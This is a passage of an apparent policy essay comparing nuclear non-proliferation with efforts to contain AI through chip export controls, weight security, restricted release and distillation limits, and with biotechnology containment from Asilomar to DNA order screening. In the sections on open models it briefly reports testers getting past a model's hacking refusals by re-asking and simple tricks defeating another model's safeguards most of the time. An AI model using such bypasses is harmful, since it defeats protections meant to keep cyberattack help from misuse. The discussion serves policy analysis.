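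A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm that supplied Urenco. He copied centrifuge designs, noted who made the parts, and took both home to Pakistan. France backed out of selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant in 1978, but by then Khan was working on centrifuges, which offered another route to a bomb. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. He confessed on television in early 2004, after a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was intercepted. The suppliers' export rules could not stop the network because it used workshops and dealers in several countries to make or ship parts, but the seizure of the Libyan shipment helped expose it.

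In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concludes from the history of centrifuges in twenty countries that nearly any state could now build a basic one without foreign help or restricted goods, and that a secret plant would be extremely hard to find. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 of the countries succeeded with very modest resources, and Kemp thinks technology stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s. He wants policymakers to pay more attention to why governments want the bomb.

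Libya is an awkward case for Kemp, because it had money and ready-made parts and still failed. A centrifuge programme needs competent managers as well as a design, and some governments lack such managers. But the timing supports him, because the number of new weapons programmes fell as centrifuges became easier to build. It should have risen if scarce technology had been the main obstacle. By then, the main restraints must have been the wish to avoid sanctions, the protection of allies and a lack of interest.

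Fissile material is still a chokepoint, but the plant that produces it no longer has to be the size of a small town. Export controls can slow a programme and expose it when it tries to buy parts, as happened to Libya, but they are a weak barrier on their own.

### Accidents with permitted weapons

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of its eight crew died. One of the bombs, about 250 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, came down by parachute and went through most of its arming steps. In 1969 Parker Jones, a weapon safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in a secret memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster.

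No non-proliferation policy could have prevented this accident, since every version of the rules allowed the United States to have its weapons. Limiting the number of nuclear states does reduce the number of places where a similar accident can happen. A world with 25 nuclear states would have many more crews, bombers and faulty switches, and probably more wars in which one side had a bomb. But the safety of each state's weapons depends on that state's own engineering and discipline.

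Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which Vermeer lists among the unequivocal successes of nuclear governance. Here too, the non-proliferation rules are only part of the reason. The United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads aimed at each other, and some mixture of fear, moral revulsion, better communication and luck held them back. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, estimates that the nine nuclear states still had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 4,000 of them deployed.

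### The nuclear regime in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, President Putin had offered to respect the treaty's main limits for another year, but President Trump declined and said he wanted a new agreement that included China. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites the war in Ukraine and China's growing arsenal as the main obstacles to an extension.

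The end of New START affects the size of existing arsenals without creating a new nuclear state, but it makes the promise of disarmament in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) harder to believe. In May 2026 the NPT's members met for their regular review and could not agree on a final document, even after the chair had cut the draft down to the most basic principles. The two previous reviews, in 2015 and 2022, also ended without agreement. The NPT remains in force, and no country has become a nuclear state since North Korea's first test in 2006.

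Iran is the more urgent problem. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed sites* (2026) reported in November that Iran had not let IAEA inspectors into those sites since. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation says inspectors can't return until there is an agreed procedure for inspecting places damaged in war, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. The Arms Control Association notes that the IAEA had reported Iran to the Security Council by October.

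Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the attacks, and International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that the stockpile's fate remains uncertain. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. Iran would normally enrich it further before making weapons, but it has already done most of the enrichment work. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of such material within one month, but its inspectors have been shut out for well over a year.

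The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon by wrecking the plants. It also left inspectors not knowing where the uranium was, and it may have given Iran's leaders a stronger reason to want a bomb. Other governments can compare Iran, which had inspectors and no bomb when it was attacked, with North Korea, which expelled its inspectors, tested a weapon and has not been attacked.

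## Is anything in AI as controllable as fissile material?

Inspectors may have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, but they know roughly how much there was, and Iran can't have copied it to make more. Fissile material has three other properties that help inspectors. Every nuclear weapon needs it, most organisations could not build a plant to make it, and it leaves physical signs, such as radiation and dust.

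AI has three possible equivalents of fissile material: the advanced chips that train and run models, the models' weights, and access to models that stay on their developers' servers.

| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Weights | Access through the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a user do without it? | No | Not to train a leading model, though a weaker one needs fewer | Yes, if another model is as good | Yes, once an equally good model is open |
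| Is it hard to make? | Yes | Yes | Yes, the first time | Only the developer can grant it |
| Can outsiders detect it? | Yes | Only in large numbers | No | No, but the developer can see every request |
| Can people copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost | They can copy some of the model's abilities from its answers |

### Chips and the few companies that make them

Chips are the closest thing in AI to fissile material. In one respect they are easier to control, because no country can make a leading AI chip alone, while even poor and isolated countries have managed to enrich uranium.

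Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them with ASML's machines. Each machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of tin a second. The tin gives off extreme ultraviolet light, which mirrors focus to print patterns less than a hundred atoms wide. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Klyman and Piliero reject most of the nuclear comparison but accept that chips, like fissile material, are finite physical inputs.

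Chips are harder to detect than this supply chain might suggest. A data centre with 100,000 of them draws roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, so it will be visible to satellites and electricity companies. But a cluster of 750 draws about one megawatt, which is normal for a factory. Control is also harder because customers can rent chips over the internet without ever having them in the country, which is impossible with plutonium.

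### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States began restricting China's supply on 7 October 2022, with rules on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The rules applied to chips that both calculated and exchanged data quickly. Nvidia therefore sold Chinese customers the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

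The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added fast memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls.

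After that, American policy changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also blocked sales of the H20 chip to China in April and allowed them again in July. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* recounts.

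The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials would now judge each application to sell H200s to China on its merits instead of presuming that they would refuse it. The seller had to show that the sale would not delay chips for American customers, and that it would ship no more than half as many to China as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples. The buyer had to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Several of these conditions protect the American supply of chips but do little to limit what a Chinese company can train with the chips it buys.

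Then the Chinese government restricted imports. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China in August 2026 but forecast no data-centre revenue there. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (The Express Tribune, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would be worth $18 billion.

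Even if the true number is much smaller, Beijing was turning away a great deal of computing power. An H200 running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Ten thousand of them would need about 290 days to do 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. In theory, 600,000 would need five days, though connecting so many to train one model would be extremely difficult.

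A government that wants a bomb does not usually refuse plutonium, but Beijing refused American chips. It wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and American controls gave it a good reason. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who expect more pressure to speed up the move to domestic chips. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in portraying the controls as backfiring, but Beijing's willingness to leave H200s in a warehouse suggests that the experts' prediction is reasonable.

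### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Some Chinese companies have obtained chips that the United States never approved. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nobody outside the smuggling trade knows the number to within a factor of ten, whereas the IAEA worries about losing track of as little as 8 kg of plutonium.

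Since 2024, American investigators have been looking at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into whether foreign companies diverted chips to China (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026).

Renting was a larger gap, because it was often legal. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the Commerce Department confirmed in June that chips going to a company with its headquarters in China needed a licence. But a Chinese company could still use chips that belonged to somebody else, in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this in November. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

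Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that someone will pass the chips on.

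"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. To find a chip's score, regulators multiply its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H200s could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. The limit would therefore stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips in one place to train a leading model, but not one that was close to the leading models two years ago. Data centres that work as a single unit count together towards the limit, but a company could still rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected ones. That would be awkward for training one large model but would work well for running many copies of a finished one.

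### How much the controls slowed Chinese developers

Nobody has directly measured the effect of the controls on Chinese models, since that would require knowing how good the models would have been without them. Researchers can measure only how far Chinese models trail the best ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models in spring 2026. In a later test, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

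A gap of six to eight months doesn't show whether the controls worked well or hardly mattered, because American companies had more money and an earlier start and might have been ahead anyway. The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies comes from the companies themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

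The controls have probably limited the quantity of AI in China more than its quality. A company can train one good model with a modest number of chips, but it needs far more to serve hundreds of millions of customers or run huge numbers of AI agents. Chinese companies face growing demand for computing power, according to the Reuters report on the H200. Limiting quantity is closer to capping the size of a country's nuclear arsenal than to preventing it from having the bomb.

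### Why one theft of weights is permanent

A chip smuggled into China provides only one chip's computing power, but someone who steals a model's weights can make a thousand copies within a week. The developer can't recover the weights, because the thief may have hidden copies anywhere.

Weights are also small. A model with two trillion of them, at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Sending that much data out of a building at 100 megabits a second takes

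(2 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁸ = 160,000 seconds, or just under two days.

One defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit a second, copying the weights out would take about six months, which gives guards a good chance of noticing. Customers could still use the model because they need only its answers, and text takes up little space. A popular model would need a higher limit, and no limit would stop an employee from carrying out a drive containing the weights.

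Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), described 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security by the attackers each should withstand:

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
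| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies, when the target is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND thought that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would take years of work and help from national security agencies. Level 3 would keep most terrorists out but would not protect a model that the Chinese or Russian government badly wanted.

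American law briefly treated AI model weights as something like a nuclear material. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required developers to get permission before sending the most advanced weights to many countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the requirement applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The government never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights.

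### What an open release does to later controls

This security is pointless if another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. A developer that publishes weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or improve the safeguards on copies already in use, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). When AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model refused a few hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals simply by asking again.

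AISI argues that an open release is irreversible, so a government that discovers a danger six months later can restrict only the chips needed to run the model. It does not oppose open models, which it uses for its own safety research and which let hospitals and banks keep their data on their own machines.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months.

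Estimates of the gap between open and closed models are a little longer for hacking. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, and four to seven months by July 2026. One of its tests simulated an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, got about as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test is better evidence of the gap between models than of what either could do to a well-run company. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

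The latest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so anyone could download a comparable model five months after Mythos 5 came out.

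Open models may be further behind than some of these numbers suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model, deliberately or not, for questions they have seen. A fair summary is that open models are four to ten months behind, with the gap in hacking nearer four.

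### Restricted release and Claude Mythos

A developer that keeps its weights private can use managed access, a kind of control that the IAEA has never had.

Anthropic used this control in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. The company describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from start to finish without human help. Anthropic offered it to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing instead of selling it to everyone. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

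The head start lasted about four months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model, too, can build complete exploits. In the paper's tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open models are dangerous. But researchers outside Anthropic also found GLM-5.3 very capable.

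Some of those researchers tested it on Firefox. Mozilla publishes Firefox's security fixes before sending them to users, so for a while anyone can read a fix and work out what flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could do this on its own for six recent versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 of computing.

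Finding the 10,000 vulnerabilities helps defenders only once the repairs reach people's computers. Until then, a published repair can help attackers, which complicates the case for giving defenders a head start.

Governments have not adapted to the difference between open and closed models. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of some closed models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also presents a case for open models. Hugging Face, which hosts them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive says that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions. A critic in the article replies that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

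### Distillation

A customer can copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing the model. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. In the original version, the weaker model also learns from the probability that the stronger one assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the words, which contain less information but are often sufficient to teach the weaker model the stronger one's way of solving problems.

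On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

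Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models, which matters for containment. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason that Chinese models have caught up, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Evidence about particular models is thin. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports only a suspicion among researchers at the security company Graphistry that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, and Z.ai did not comment.

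Distillation probably doesn't explain everything. A follower still needs its own chips, data and engineers to train a model good enough to learn from the answers. But distillation lets it skip some of the most expensive experiments, and is very hard to prevent. The original model's developer can look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but they can spread their questions over thousands of accounts. The only complete protection is to keep the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a company can't do that with everything it sells.

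### How falling costs weaken a control

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose that some harmful use of AI costs $1 million today. At that rate it would cost

$1,000,000 ÷ 13 ≈ $77,000 after one year, and

$1,000,000 ÷ 13² ≈ $6,000 after two.

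A control that relied on the price would exclude nearly all criminals today, and in two years hardly any.

The actual figure varies a lot by task. In one Epoch example, the cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months, a drop of more than 80-fold a year. AISI compared open models with slightly older closed ones on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. GLM-5.2 was about 2.5 times cheaper than its closed counterpart, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper than a different closed model. Part of that difference reflects what companies choose to charge.

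All of these figures measure the cost of running a model that is already trained. The cost of training a model falls more slowly. Ho and colleagues (2024), cited in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halves about every eight months. This is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a plausible range of roughly 1.8 to 5.3, and is close to the threefold fall that Scher and colleagues cite. The estimate uses models from 2012 to 2023, before most of the reinforcement learning that developers now rely on, so the current rate may well differ.

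At the end of 2024, DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Two years is three halvings on this estimate, so a model as good as V3 would now cost about $700,000 to train. Across the estimate's range, the figure could be anywhere from $200,000 to $1.7 million. Cheaper chips would reduce it further.

Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to be able to pause AI development, suggest that a panel of experts lower the limits on computation whenever a developer reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before.

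### How long a capability can be delayed

How controllable an AI capability is depends on who is trying to get it and whether anyone publishes it. For hacking skills like those of Claude Mythos Preview, restricted release gave defenders about four months, and recent estimates of how long such a lead lasts suggest that they should plan for four to seven. A criminal who wants to run such a model at home may have to wait a little longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or sometimes less.

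If no developer published a model with a particular capability, and nobody stole one, a small group would have to train its own. It might have to wait several years before it could afford to, because the cost of training falls fairly slowly. Toner's adaptation buffer is this long only under those conditions, and Chinese companies currently publish models close to the frontier every few months. A government that wants a long delay for one especially dangerous skill, such as designing viruses, would therefore need those companies' cooperation more than another rule about chips.

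Chip controls can last longer against activities that need enormous computing power at once, such as running hundreds of thousands of AI researchers. How long they last depends on China's ability to make its own chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of a type of chipmaking machine that only ASML sells, and that people close to the project considered 2030 a realistic date for working chips. If they are right, American controls might restrict the scale of Chinese AI for a few more years, provided that Washington stops changing its policy on them.

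Suppose that the controls keep a rival seven months behind for the next decade. The rival will never have the newest model, which may be very valuable in a war or a race to automate research. But it will still get every dangerous capability seven months after the leader does. By contrast, a country without fissile material in 1970 could be no closer to a bomb today, because a bomb still needs several kilograms of it.

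## What can be contained in biotechnology?

Biologists have tried both halting and containing the same technology, less than a year apart. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. To copy it, they usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that an altered strain might escape and make people ill.

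### From a pause to containment

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Paul Berg of Stanford, the letter's first signatory, says in DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg* that it left a wide variety of experiments alone. People nevertheless often remember it as a ban on the whole field.

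Scientists everywhere complied, according to National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, although nobody was inspecting laboratories to make sure. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to start again. They agreed that most of the work should resume under precautions that, in the words of Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". They set out four levels:

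| Risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard and expect it to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The new organism is unlikely to be more harmful than the old one | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray |
| Moderate | The organism could well cause disease or disturb an ecosystem | Gloves, and lower air pressure so that air flows into the room |
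| High | The harm could be severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste |

The conference's newer idea was biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned both ideas into rules in 1976. At the second of the three grades of biological containment, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside, or about ten from a spill of a billion.

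The new system kept the halt on a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs, even in the best laboratories.

The rules soon became looser. In 1977 a workshop of experts agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. NIH lowered many of the containment levels in 1978 and again in 1980. In 1981 it exempted research with that strain, which about 80 per cent of studies used, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, proposed making the rules voluntary, but in 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions it funded. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) reported that thousands of laboratories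 had made millions of recombinant clones and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

This is a good example of containment working as its supporters intend. The scientists started with strict precautions, paid for experiments to test the risk, and relaxed the rules when the results were reassuring. It was also an unusually easy case, because the feared danger turned out to be mostly absent and the system never had to stop a determined person from doing something dangerous.

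Containment also depended on who funded the research. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate, so private companies could ignore the federal rules, though many chose to follow them. NIH is now preparing to replace the old guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a policy that would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research.

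### Who was missing from Asilomar

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* quotes him and adds that Americans dominated the meeting, that nobody came from the developing world, and that the people writing the recommendations stood to gain most from lenient ones. The organisers excluded ethics and biological weapons from the agenda. The participants also didn't consider the deliberate release of modified organisms by companies, which later caused years of conflict over genetically modified crops.

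Even some of the relevant scientists were absent. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, notes that the participants probably lacked knowledge of several fields needed to judge the risks, such as the epidemiology of infectious disease. Two participants, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against the final statement.

Cobb (2025) recounts in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly applied to patent a key technique. If this had come out at the time, the scientists' effort to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

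In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the higher-risk recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT for six months while a board of residents studied them. The board included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions. Their decision undermines the fear that ordinary people would simply ban what they didn't understand, though it doesn't prove that the public would always agree with scientists.

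A wider agenda makes agreement harder, though. About 300 people returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for a much more diverse meeting. They published 27 statements, each of which needed the support of only a tenth of those attending. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that the work could be kept under control in 1975 because "a very tiny number of people" did it. The tools are now cheap and widespread.

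### Why germs are harder to guard than plutonium

Nuclear inspectors track material by weight, which doesn't work for organisms because they multiply. A harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, so with enough food, one cell could in theory become about a billion (2³⁰) in ten hours. A thief therefore needs only a speck, and the stock left in the freezer will look untouched. Germs have no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium whose loss the IAEA tries to detect.

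Unlike plutonium, most dangerous germs exist in nature, where they infect people or animals. The equipment for growing microbes is standard in vaccine factories and breweries. Germs give off no radiation, and a laboratory that grows them doesn't need an unusual amount of electricity.

The main protection is that the work is difficult, as the cult Aum Shinrikyo discovered. A lack of skill is a much less dependable barrier than a lack of material, because people can learn skills.

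Smallpox is the closest thing in biology to a controllable material, because vaccination wiped it out in nature. The last person to die of it, in 1978, was Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham medical school. The virus had probably escaped from a laboratory in her building. After that, the World Health Organization persuaded governments to destroy their samples or send them to one of two laboratories, in the United States and the Soviet Union.

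The number of laboratories matters even if every one of them is careful. Suppose that each has a one in 500 chance of a serious leak in any year. With two laboratories, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 0.4 per cent. With fifty, it is

1 − (499/500)⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

Concentrating the smallpox samples made an accident much less likely. It did not protect against a custodian with bad intentions, and defectors later revealed that the Soviet Union had been preparing smallpox for use as a weapon. DNA synthesis has since weakened this control too, because a virus no longer has to come from a stored sample.

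### A treaty without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons in war, so governments could keep developing them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, also bans their development, production and stockpiling. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) explains that the convention's drafters defined the ban broadly, by hostile purpose, so that new discoveries would not make it obsolete. For example, a laboratory may grow a dangerous germ to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

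That definition makes sense for a dual-use science, but compliance with it is very hard to check. An inspector can measure how enriched uranium is, whereas a flask of bacteria looks the same whatever its owner plans to do with it. The convention also doesn't provide for inspectors, and it has a permanent staff of about four people, compared with roughly 2,500 at the IAEA.

The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. It set up a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and used the new genetics to develop weapons. According to Cobb, members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the secret programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the size of the programme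 only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

In June 1982, the NIH committee considered adding a ban on biological weapons to its own rules. Johnson reports that it decided against this because the convention's ban was already broad enough. The convention's broad wording had not restrained the Soviet Union.

Inspections would have helped, though probably less than they do with nuclear weapons. After the Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered the nuclear programme within months, but Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. The inspectors had become suspicious partly because import records showed Iraq had bought far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing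 that the system would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI.

### Checking orders for DNA

Iraq's purchases suggest looking for a chokepoint among suppliers. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA instead of making it. They send the sequence they want to a company, which gives the company a chance to stop a dangerous order.

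To screen a DNA order, the company uses software to compare it with sequences from dangerous germs and toxins, and a member of staff examines any match. The company also checks whether the customer works where they claim to and whether their laboratory does research that would need this DNA, which makes screening a form of managed access.

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Members of the main industry group committed to it have estimated their share of the world market at about 80 per cent. That figure overstates the protection screening provides, because a well-informed criminal will go to a company that doesn't screen. Screening also costs money, so companies that do it have to compete with cheaper ones that don't.

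The published tests have had mixed results. In 2024 researchers at MIT described an FBI-approved test in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order they should have stopped. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software missed many toxins redesigned by AI. After an update, the software caught an average of 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Microsoft's test of the software shows that developers can improve it quickly once they know about a weakness. MIT's test of companies is more worrying, because good software doesn't help if a company fails to act on its warnings.

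Governments have begun to make screening compulsory, but only in part:

- In the United States, a new policy covers scientists who receive federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable and urges Congress to extend it to all buyers. Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also notes that American screening rules don't bind the whole private market.
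- Britain published guidance in October 2024 for both suppliers and customers, which they could follow voluntarily.
- The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening a legal duty for companies selling in the EU.

The American policy, like the NIH rules of 1976, does not cover work done without federal funding. That gap was small in 1976 because nearly everyone who could do the work had a federal grant. It is larger now that a start-up or a hobbyist can order DNA.

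Benchtop synthesisers, which worried the professor at Suleyman's seminar, create another gap because their owners don't have to send an order to anyone. Regulators could require manufacturers to vet each buyer and build machines that check a sequence before printing it. The built-in check has the same weakness as the proposed AI chips that stop working without a licence, because the owner has the machine and plenty of time to tamper with it. The manufacturer still has some control as long as the machine needs supplies from it.

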